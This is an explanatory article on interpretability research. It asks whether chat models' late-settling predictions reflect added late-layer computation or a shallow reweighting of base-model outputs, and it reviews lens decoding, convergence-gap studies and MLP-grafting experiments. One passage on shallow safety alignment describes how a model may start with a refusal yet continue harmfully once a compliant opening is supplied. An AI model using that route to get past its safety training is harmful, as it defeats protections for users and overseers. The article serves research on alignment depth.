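# Does post-training add computation in a language model's late layers, or reweight what the base model already predicted?

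## Background and the two readings

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers make an assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then adjusts the base model until it answers questions and follows requests. Most post-trained models in this literature are assistants, which researchers call chat models or instruction-tuned models.

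A base model and its chat version have the same layers in the same order, with somewhat different weights. Researchers who decode a provisional next-word prediction from each layer find that the chat model's prediction tends to settle in a later layer than the base model's. The chat model's late layers may be doing additional computation that the base model never did, or the base model's prediction may already be in place by then, with the late layers only adjusting it slightly.

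If assistant behaviour comes from a small reweighting of the base model's predictions, the original predictions remain in the model, and a small counter-edit may bring them back. If post-training instead adds computation in the late layers that the base model lacked, a small edit should neither copy that computation nor cancel it cleanly.

### How a transformer produces its next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens*, a teaching tool for people outside the field (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The transformer then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which modifies it.

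Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a position in the text read from earlier positions but not later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention carries information about "Eiffel" to the final word, where the model has to predict "Paris". The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts.

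Both parts add their output to the running vector and do not replace it. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus two contributions from each layer, so we can ask what the late layers contributed. "Late layers" here means roughly the last 40 percent, or about 13 layers in a model with 32, and the "upstream state" is the residual stream as it enters them. The late layers' contribution can be misleading on its own, because the same layers add something different when the upstream state changes.

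After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7, and raising it by 3 multiplies them by about 20. These conversions are useful for interpreting the many experiments that report their effects in logits.

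The model then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. A 200-token response takes 200 runs, each through the whole stack of layers. So "early" and "late" can refer to depth in the stack or to position in the response, which are unrelated.

### Decoding a prediction from a middle layer

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The residual stream in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers at every layer, and the unembedding expects a list of exactly that length. Nothing prevents one from applying the unembedding early. This is the logit lens:

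$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

It amounts to deleting the contributions of all the layers after $\ell$ and looking at what the model would have predicted. In GPT-2, the results often made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and even later layers gave good guesses.

The post also gives an example of what the lens misses. GPT-2 read a text that explains what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then begins the same phrase again. The model correctly predicted that "plasma" would come next, but the word reached the top of the decoded list only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept some record of it all along, but the lens did not show this record as a candidate for the next word.

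The general problem is that the unembedding only works on vectors in the last layer's format, and middle layers may use a different one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers.

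Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before it decodes:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are trained separately, with the model frozen. The training target is the model's own final distribution, not the correct next word, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. But a lens trained on this target may skip straight to the final prediction, and Barez and colleagues warn that the correction can hide intermediate steps. The two lenses can also give different results for the same layer. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), very common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens but are a minority there under the logit lens.

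Neither lens shows what the model uses. A token may be readable in layer 15 and have no effect on later computation. A model can also use information that the lenses fail to recover. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) demonstrates this with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. One such vector made a Llama base model name a country's capital with 88 percent accuracy, while both lenses recovered the answer only about 6 percent of the time. The tuned lens in that study could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so a full matrix might have recovered more. Even so, a lens's failure to recover an answer is weak evidence that a layer contains nothing relevant.

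The lens might also fit one model better than the other when comparing a base model with a chat model. Belrose and colleagues tested this by taking a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B and applying it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output on web text, and not significantly different on assistant conversations. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models from 2023.

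### Measuring the distance between predictions

To say when a model has settled, one needs a number for how far apart two predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If it is computed with the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

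*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) defines the convergence gap as the KL divergence from a layer's decoded prediction to the same model's final prediction. Suppose the final prediction gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1. If a middle layer decodes to an even split, the gap at that layer is 0.51 nats. If the split a few layers later is 0.8 to 0.2, the gap has fallen to 0.04 nats. The model has settled once the gap becomes small and stays small in all later layers.

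KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Between the even split and the final prediction, it is 0.51 nats with the even split first and 0.37 nats with the final prediction first. Zhou puts the layer's prediction first, while the training objective of the tuned lens puts the final prediction first, so numbers from different studies are not always comparable. The convergence gap, which compares two layers of one model, is also easy to confuse with the KL divergence between the final predictions of two models, because both are measured in nats. A chat model's final predictions could differ very little from its base model's and still settle at a much later layer.

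### What post-training consists of

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows how a base model responds to a question. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The model can supply the fact, but it doesn't stop after answering.

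Developers have three main ways to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers, still predicting one token at a time. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as code with unit tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), summarizes the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment.

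Post-training has changed over time. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes the typical process as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and does not mention training on problems with checkable answers. A result about a chat model from that period may therefore not apply to a model that spent much of its post-training on mathematics and code.

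Chat models also receive their input in a chat template, which wraps each message in markers that show where a turn begins and who is speaking. The base model has had little or no training on these markers. An experimenter comparing the two models must either give them different inputs or give the chat model an input without its usual format. Zhou treats the template as part of the chat model and tests separately how much of an effect remains without it.

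Post-training may update every number in the model, but it need not. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the addition takes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. A steering vector for the same model has only 4,096 numbers.

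Researchers use patching to find out which parts of a model matter for a given output. They replace part of one computation with the corresponding part of another and measure what changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the residual stream at one layer and position, then runs the second prompt and swaps in the saved vector at the same place. If the model now outputs "Paris", that vector carried enough information to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information may have travelled by another route.

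The same operation works across models. A chat model inherits its layout from its base model, so an experimenter can feed the base model's upstream state into the chat model's late layers, or the reverse. The two parts of this hybrid were never trained together, so it may perform badly because they are mismatched rather than because an ability is missing.

### The deliberation reading and the override reading

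On the deliberation reading, late settling reflects additional computation in the late layers. "Deliberation" here does not imply thought or awareness. Every layer multiplies matrices, so the reading needs a narrower criterion for what counts as computation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), a study of depth in general, distinguishes layers that combine earlier results into new ones for further layers to build on from layers that make small adjustments to an existing prediction. On the deliberation reading, the late layers of post-trained models combine results. The reading fails if a simple edit, fixed in advance, brings the base model's output close to the post-trained model's output on prompts that were not used to choose the edit.

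On the override reading, late settling reflects a shallow edit that reweights a prediction the base model already makes. Reweighting means multiplying each of the base model's probabilities by its own factor, then rescaling them so that they add up to one. This is equivalent to adding a number to each logit.

The override reading is trivially true unless it includes the claim that the factors are simple. As long as the base model gives every token some probability, however small, multiplying its probabilities by the right factors can produce any other distribution. Simple factors might favour the same few tokens on most prompts, such as the openings of polite answers, or depend on one coarse property of the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. The reading fails if the right factors vary so much from prompt to prompt that finding them amounts to doing the task.

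Given the question "What is 17 times 24?", a base model may assign most of its probability to another exam question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. If it also ranks 408 above the other numbers, the chat model could answer correctly through an override, which would only make exam questions less likely and numbers more likely. Deliberation would mean that the base model ranks the numbers no better than chance and the chat model's late layers compute the product.

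These two cases are not the only possibilities. The base model might represent 408 in its middle layers but never turn it into an answer. Post-training could then have changed the readout, which is how represented information becomes an answer. This would add no new knowledge, but simply reweighting the base model's output couldn't reproduce it, because the output never contained the information. The important change might also be in the earlier layers, with the late layers settling later only because they receive different input. The right account may also differ between refusing a request and solving an equation.

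### Four senses of "shallow"

Much of the disagreement over these readings comes from the word "shallow", which researchers use for at least four different properties.

A change can be shallow in the sense that it sits few layers from the output. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They freeze a base model's transformer layers and train only an addition to its unembedding matrix, minimizing the KL divergence between the resulting output and the chat model's. They count whatever this addition captures as superficial, because the unembedding matrix cannot move information between positions in the text and can only change the scores that tokens receive from a finished vector.

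Safety researchers more often use "shallow" to mean only a few tokens into the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses this sense in its title, but notes that safety may have other kinds of depth. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines alignment as shallow when training mainly changes the model's predictions near the start of a response and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. Such a model may begin its response with a refusal, but continue with a harmful answer if someone else supplies a compliant opening.

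"Shallow" can also mean that the change takes few bits or few parameters to describe. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this exact. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\},$$

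which is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. Such a program might contain a handful of training examples, a set of LoRA weights or a carefully written prompt. The definition puts all three on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum itself, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The paper does not set a length below which a change counts as superficial, since no principled cut-off seems to exist.

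Finally, a change can be shallow in the sense that the new model's predictions stay close to the base model's. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions on the same text measures this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* uses a coarser measure. It runs the base model on the chat model's response and records how highly the base model ranks each token the chat model chose.

A change can be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another. The addition that Chen and colleagues train comes after all the transformer layers, as close to the output as possible. Yet in Llama 2 7B the unembedding matrix has 4,096 trainable numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, about 131 million in total. A steering vector at layer 5 of the same model has only 4,096 numbers, but 27 layers of computation follow it.

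Suppose that a base model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" 1 percent of the time, and that post-training raises this to 95 percent and changes nothing else. The two models then differ only at the first token, where they are about 4.2 nats apart. Averaged over a 200-token response, the distance is about 0.02 nats per token. A researcher could correctly call this change large or small, depending on the measure, even though it can determine whether the user gets a refusal or an answer.

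A small distance between two models also doesn't mean that the tokens they disagree on are easy to choose. In one word problem from the paper by Chen and colleagues, a customer buys pastries for 204, 160 and 330 dollars, for a total of 694. Given the same working up to that point, the base model's top choice for the first digit of the total is 8 and the chat model's is 6. If the models agreed on every other token, their average distance over the response would be tiny. But a general preference for 6 over 8 would not get the next sum right, because the correct digit depends on the three amounts, and some part of the model has to add them.

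### What each reading predicts

The two readings lead to different expectations for four kinds of experiment.

| Test | Deliberation reading | Override reading |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding intermediate layers | The chat model's answer takes shape only in the late layers, and even a good decoder does not find it earlier | The base model's preferred token is readable first, and one of a small set of substitutes displaces it near the end |
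| Moving late layers between models | The chat model's late layers lose much of their effect on the base model's upstream state | The late layers give much the same push whichever model supplies the upstream state |
| Measuring how small an edit suffices | Small edits leave a gap, and the gap is widest where an answer takes several steps to work out | A small edit to the base model reproduces nearly all of the change, including on new prompts |
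| Reversing the training | Reversal costs the model abilities that the base model did not have | Brief further training or the removal of one component brings back the base model's behaviour, with its abilities intact |

None of these tests is decisive alone. If a lens decodes an answer only in the late layers, those layers may have computed it, or the model may have had it much earlier in a format the lens could not read. Displacement is stronger evidence, because the lens must first show the base model's token and then show another token replacing it.

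The logic of moving late layers comes from *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), which tests whether a post-trained model's late layers have their full effect on an upstream state from the base model or depend on the early layers that changed with them. Zhou swaps the late layers twice, once on each model's upstream state, and compares the effects. Equal effects mean that the late change is self-contained. This fits the override reading but does not establish it, because late layers that had learned to add could do so just as well on the base model's upstream state if that state already held the amounts from the pastry problem. Unequal effects are also ambiguous, because a simple override might depend on a signal, such as "this request is harmful", that only the chat model's earlier layers produce.

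The location of a small edit affects what it shows about post-training. A prompt of a few dozen bytes that asks a model to reason step by step can lead it to generate hundreds of tokens of working. Similarly, a single vector added in a middle layer may trigger an elaborate computation that the base model could already perform. In that case, the size of the edit limits how much information post-training had to add, but not how much computation the model does when it runs. An edit to the final logits is a stricter test of the override reading because no layers remain after it to perform further computation.

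Reversal is the easiest of the four to misread. Post-training can be easy to undo under either reading, because slight damage can break an intricate mechanism and a small reweighting can be easily removed. The model's behavior afterwards is better evidence. If the base model's predictions return and performance on unrelated tasks holds up, those predictions were probably there throughout. If the model only gets worse, it could have lost either added computation or a reweighting.

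## Chat models settle on their next word later than base models

The main evidence that chat models settle later comes from Zhou's *The Convergence Gap*, which compares six chat models with their base models. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the 4B versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, all small by current standards. Zhou averages the convergence gap at each layer over at least 160,000 tokens per model. In all six pairs, the chat model stays further from its final prediction than the base model does through much of the network.

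"Late" again means about the last 40 percent of the model, or layers 19 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B, counting from zero. Some measurements use only the final fifth, about six layers. A calculation with several steps could fit into 13 layers, so a difference in this region need not come from a change made to the output in the very last layers.

### Controls for confidence and for the decoder

Chat models tend to be more confident than base models, and this alone could produce a larger gap. In the earlier example, an even split between two tokens was 0.51 nats from a final prediction of 0.9 to 0.1. If the final prediction were 0.99 to 0.01, the gap would be 1.61 nats, even though the middle layer's prediction is the same.

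Post-training does sharpen predictions in this way. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with public intermediate models. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the first answer token on factual questions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and it fell from 3.6 nats in the base model to 1.9 nats in the finished chat model.

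Zhou controls for this by matching positions where the two models end up about equally certain, based on the probability of the top token, the entropy of the final prediction and the margin between the top two tokens. The matching retains at least 80 percent of the positions. Among matched positions, the chat models' late gap is still larger by 0.425 nats with the logit lens (95 percent interval 0.356 to 0.493) and by 0.762 nats with the tuned lens (0.709 to 0.814).

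The positive result is more credible because both lenses give it. The logit lens tends to miss predictions, while the tuned lens may find ones that the model has not made. For example, when *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applied a tuned lens directly to the input vectors, before any layer had run, the output had a correlation above 0.90 with the statistics of which word tends to follow another. One of the two estimates is nearly twice the other, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

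Two further checks do not use the final prediction. The first adds up how much the decoded prediction changes between neighbouring layers, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Chat models have slightly more of this change in their remaining layers (+0.052). The second counts how often the top-ranked token still changes in the remaining layers. Chat models average 0.203 more changes, or about one extra change for every five predictions. Growing confidence cannot explain these extra changes, because scaling up all the logits does not change their order. In some cases, then, the late layers of chat models change which token ranks first.

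### The role of the chat template

In Zhou's main comparison, the chat models get their usual template and the base models get plain text. The models also write different responses, so differences in the text could explain part of the gap.

To separate these effects, Zhou has each chat model write one response per prompt, then feeds that fixed response token by token to the base model and to the chat model with and without its template. The experiment records each layer's prediction of the next word. A second version replays text that the base model wrote. Both versions use four of the six pairs. The table gives the difference in late gap between the chat model and the base model, in nats.

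| Text replayed | Positions compared | Chat model with template | Chat model without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's response | All | +1.181 | +0.549 |
| Chat model's response | Matched for final certainty | +0.548 | +0.202 |
| Base model's continuation | All | +0.610 | +0.429 |
| Base model's continuation | Matched for final certainty | +0.025 | +0.012 |

Without the template, the difference on the chat model's own response shrinks by more than half but stays clearly above zero, so the template explains only part of it. On the base model's text, the difference nearly disappears after matching, and the intervals for both figures in the bottom row include zero. Chat models may settle late mainly when they are continuing something that looks like an assistant's response. However, the matching worked less well on the base model's text, and the interval for the first figure (−0.183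 to +0.233) is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction.

Zhou treats the template as part of the chat model because plain text is an unusual input for it, which is a good reason to use the template when describing how chat models normally behave. But the dependence of late settling on the template matters when asking what the late layers do, because it means late settling is partly a response to a signal in the input that earlier layers have to detect and pass on.

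*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour passes from attention to MLPs, found a similar pattern in six pairs of base and chat models. Post-training strengthened the layers' contributions along this pathway in every pair, even when both models were given the same plain text. These contributions were strongly concentrated in the late layers when the chat template was used, but how they were spread across the layers varied between models without it.

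### When models commit to a confident answer

Huang and colleagues measure settling in a simpler way, by asking when the eventual winner takes the lead for good. They decode each layer at the first token of an answer and define the commitment layer as

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \arg\max z_{\ell'} = \arg\max z_L \ \text{for all } \ell' \ge \ell\},$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the decoded logits at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer. They apply this to the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, on factual questions from two public collections. Only confident answers count, which means those whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95. (The average is a geometric mean.)

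| Model | Layers | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, chat | Wrong answers, base | Wrong answers, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 27.19 | 27.26 | 27.94 | 28.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 31.59 | 35.35 | 32.12 | 35.34 |

The chat version of Qwen settles on its next word three to four layers later than the base version, close to the final layer. The chat and base versions of Mistral settle within half a layer of each other. So, at least by this measure, post-training does not always make a model settle later.

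Base models rarely give confident wrong answers, so their figures come from few examples. Out of 22,267 questions, base Mistral gave 97 such answers and base Qwen gave 50, while the other groups in the table each contain 500 answers. The experiment also relies on the logit lens alone. Belrose and colleagues found a bias in this lens that lasted until the very end of the network, which could make any model appear to commit late. The difference between the two versions of Qwen is therefore more informative than the layer numbers, although the lens could also fit one version less well than the other.

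The paper's better-known result is that in Mistral, the margin between the top two logits stays below about 0.3 up to layer 26 and then exceeds 4 within three layers. Huang and colleagues describe this as overconfidence emerging late. But selecting confident answers guarantees much of the final margin. If a token has a probability of 0.95, its logit must be at least 2.9 above the next highest, in base and chat models alike.

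The paper is also inconsistent about the comparison with base models. The main text reports the same late surge for confident answers of every kind and high entropy in every group until layer 26, but an appendix describes modest margins in base models and a sharp drop in the chat models' entropy by layer 16. If the appendix is right, part of the change happens well before the late layers. Post-training clearly makes confident errors more common, since Mistral's rose from 97 to 1,366, but these counts come from final outputs and don't show where in the network the change occurs.

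A model can appear to settle on its answer much earlier if the comparison includes fewer tokens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) decodes multiple-choice questions, ranks only the four option letters, and looks for the layer where the eventual choice rises most sharply. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, this happens at layer 18 of 32 on three of four test sets. In a chat version of Qwen3 4B, it happens at layer 25 of 36, where accuracy on a test of common sense jumps from 26 to 87 percent. A model can rank B above A, C and D at a layer where the lens still ranks some unrelated word above all four. In that case, the model has already chosen its answer, and the late layers only have to raise it to the top of the full vocabulary.

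The same study fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on 8,000 to 10,000 multiple-choice questions per test set. Accuracy rose, but the layer where the models settled on an answer did not change, so a model can learn to answer better without settling later. The experiment does not compare base models with chat models, because both were already chat models.

### Exchanging MLPs between the two models

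Decoding alone cannot identify which parts of a chat model delay its predictions, so Zhou moves MLPs between paired base and chat models and measures whether the delay moves with them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou first runs the base model on a fixed text and records the convergence gap in the final fifth of its layers. Zhou then replaces the base model's MLPs in layers 19 to 31 with the chat model's, leaving everything else unchanged, and runs this hybrid on the same text. The gap at each layer is now the distance to the hybrid's own final prediction, and the change in the gap is the effect of the graft. The reverse exchange puts the base model's MLPs into the chat model, which should make it settle earlier if those MLPs matter.

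For comparison, Zhou does the same with an early window (layers 0 to 12) and a middle window (layers 9 to 21). The figures below are averages over five pairs, in nats. They exclude DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, because only some of its MLPs run for any given token, which makes an exchange harder to interpret.

| Exchange | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
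| Base model's MLPs into the chat model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late window has the largest effect in both directions, and the signs agree in all five pairs, but the sizes vary widely. Putting the base model's late MLPs into the chat model lowers the gap by 1.015 nats in Qwen, 0.273 in Mistral and 0.142 in OLMo. The difference between Qwen and Mistral resembles the difference in their commitment layers, although the two studies use different sizes of Qwen.

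Late layers are close to the output, so any disturbance there might change the gap. Zhou tests this by replacing the effect of the true graft with random changes of matched size. On 120 prompts per pair, the true graft raises the gap by 0.327 nats, while the random changes raise it by 0.003. The effect depends on what the chat model's MLPs contribute, not only on the size of the change.

An audit in the same paper repeats the experiment on 600 prompts, with windows of several widths and positions, and weakens part of this result. The graft into the base model raises the gap in the final fifth of layers by only 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.189. The reverse exchange still has a strong effect, lowering the chat model's gap by 0.625 nats. Replacing a narrower set of MLPs just before the late window also lowers that gap, by 0.384 nats, so the effect has no sharp boundary. Zhou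 concludes that the late MLPs have the strongest influence among the windows tested but are not a self-contained module.

The audit suggests that the chat model's late MLPs are necessary for much of the delay but do little to produce it without the chat model's other parts. This counts against the simplest form of the override reading, in which the late MLPs give certain tokens the same boost regardless of input, because they should then have roughly the same effect in the base model as in the chat model. But as with exchanges of whole late stacks, an override that depends on a signal from earlier layers could produce the same result, and so could late computation.

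In *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout* (2026), the first version of *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou looks at the first token on which a base model and its chat model disagree. Putting the chat model's late MLPs into the base model raises the logit of the chat model's token, relative to the base model's token, by only 0.004 on average, although moving the attention parts as well has a larger effect. So grafted MLPs can make a base model settle on a token later without making it choose the chat model's token. The convergence gap doesn't measure which token the grafted model chooses, because it compares that model only with its own final prediction.

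Where post-training appears to act also depends on what is measured. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a preference-trained model into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured whether the base model then gave more probability to the responses people prefer. Activations from the middle layers had the most effect, while those from early or late layers had little. The experiment covers only one pair of models, but the layers that most affect when a prediction settles may differ from those that most affect which response the model gives.

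To test whether the late MLPs matter in ordinary use, Zhou had Gemma 3 4B write responses of up to 512 tokens, once as released and once with its late MLPs replaced by the base model's. Zhou chose Gemma because its effects were among the largest. On 225 prompts that test an assistant's manner, the original chat model won 94.7 percent of blind comparisons. Replacing the late MLPs lowered the average score from 4.73 to 3.93 and the share of responses that followed formatting instructions from 57 to 41 percent. Replacing the early MLPs instead left the average score almost unchanged.

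Knowledge and reasoning scores held up better. With the base model's late MLPs, the hybrid answered 29 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 31 for the original, and solved 37 of 40 reasoning problems, compared with 34. If post-training had placed essential reasoning steps in the late MLPs, the reasoning score should have fallen. These are small samples from one small model, but they suggest that its late MLPs affect how it responds more than what it says. This favours the override reading for Gemma, although solving such problems over many tokens of written working may need little new computation at any single token.

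### Why the convergence gap fits both readings

A simple example shows how a large gap can arise without any additional problem-solving. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and that layer 20 of both a base model and its chat model decodes to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The base model's remaining layers leave this prediction alone. The chat model's remaining layers add 2 to the logit of the second token, and they do so on every prompt. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ before rescaling:

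$$(0.6,\ 0.3 \times 7.39,\ 0.1) = (0.6,\ 2.22,\ 0.1) \;\rightarrow\; (0.21,\ 0.76,\ 0.03).$$

The chat model's gap at layer 20 is then

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.21} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.76} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.03} \approx 0.47 \text{ nats},$$

using unrounded probabilities. The base model's gap is zero. The chat model therefore settles later, but the late layers have only applied a fixed bonus that someone could write down in advance.

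More generally, if a token has probability $q$ at some layer and later layers give it a bonus of $b$ logits, the gap at that layer is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + q(e^b - 1)\big) - qb.$$

A bonus of 3.3 logits can produce a gap of about 1.2 nats when $q$ is around 0.26, which is as large as the biggest difference in the replay experiment. That difference is an average over many positions, so if the bonus mattered only at some of them, it would have to be larger there. But the size of the measured gaps doesn't rule out a simple edit.

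The controls do not rule out a fixed bonus either. Matching for final certainty would pair the chat model's prediction with one from the base model that also ends at 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03, perhaps for different words. If the base model had reached that prediction by layer 20, the difference would still be 0.47 nats. The bonus also changes the top-ranked token once, which adds to the count of late changes. If the late MLPs supply the bonus, swapping them between the models moves the gap from one model to the other, while a random change of the same size is unlikely to favour the second token. The controls show that late settling is more than an artefact of confidence or generic disturbance, but they were not designed to distinguish a fixed bonus from a computed answer.

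Suppose the three tokens are instead digits in the pastry problem, with 8 the most likely and 6 the second most likely. Layer 20 again decodes to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the late layers add the three prices and raise the logit of 6 by 2 because 6 is correct. The gap is still 0.47 nats. On a sum whose answer begins with 3, these layers would raise the logit of 3, while the fixed bonus would still raise the logit of 6.

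The two mechanisms differ in which tokens become more likely on which prompts, and the convergence gap discards this information. Relabeling the tokens the same way in both distributions leaves KL divergence unchanged, and averaging over positions removes any link to particular prompts. Using late-settling tokens, which some researchers call deep-thinking tokens, as a measure of effort has the same problem.

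### Looking for the base model's prediction inside the chat model

It would be more direct to measure whether the chat model's intermediate layers pass through the base model's final prediction. Both models would read the same text up to a point where they prefer different next words. At each layer $\ell$ of the chat model, one would then compute

$$D_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{chat}}_\ell \,\|\, p^{\text{base}}_L\big),$$

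where $p^{\text{base}}_L$ is the base model's final prediction. In the fixed-bonus example, $D_\ell$ is zero at layer 20 and about 0.45 nats at the end. An override should produce a pattern of this kind, in which the chat model approaches the base model's prediction and then moves away from it. If the chat model instead works out its answer from an undecided state, its layers need never come close to what the base model would have said. Positions where the two models agree are much less useful, because approaching the base model's prediction there is nearly the same as approaching the chat model's own.

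No published study appears to have measured whether chat models settle on their next word later than base models. The closest is a check in the first version of *Same Targets, Different Computation*, where Zhou decodes the chat model's state at about 60 percent of its depth. Zhou selects positions where this state does not yet favour the chat model's token over the base model's, then tests whether a different effect persists there. Because such positions exist, the chat model's preference must sometimes form in the late layers. But Zhou does not report how common they are, or whether the base model's token ranks first in the whole vocabulary at that depth, since it could outrank the chat model's token while both rank low.

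Decoding the chat model's layers requires choosing between the base and chat models' unembedding matrices, which may differ because of post-training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that the main directions of this matrix are almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B but substantially different in those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. For a pair like Qwen's, the result could depend on which matrix is used, so it would be sensible to try both.

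Failure to find the base model's prediction in the chat model would also be hard to interpret. The base model completes that prediction in its own late layers. Post-training might replace this last stage with an equally simple one, and then the base model's finished prediction would never appear at any layer of the chat model.

Finding the prediction would be stronger evidence, but the chat model could still predict the base model's 8 partway through calculating a 6, so a study would also need to record which words replace the base model's choices. If the same few words did so on most prompts, a simple override would explain them. A fixed list of bonuses could not explain replacements that were right for each new sum.

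## Whether late settling is a sign of harder thinking

The convergence gap measures how late a model settles, but not what its late layers accomplish. If those layers do useful extra work, responses with more late-settling tokens should be right more often. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, using models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their results are the best evidence for the deliberation reading.

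### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues decode every layer with the logit lens and measure how far its prediction is from the final one. Their distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{t,\ell} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,\ell}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,\ell}),$$

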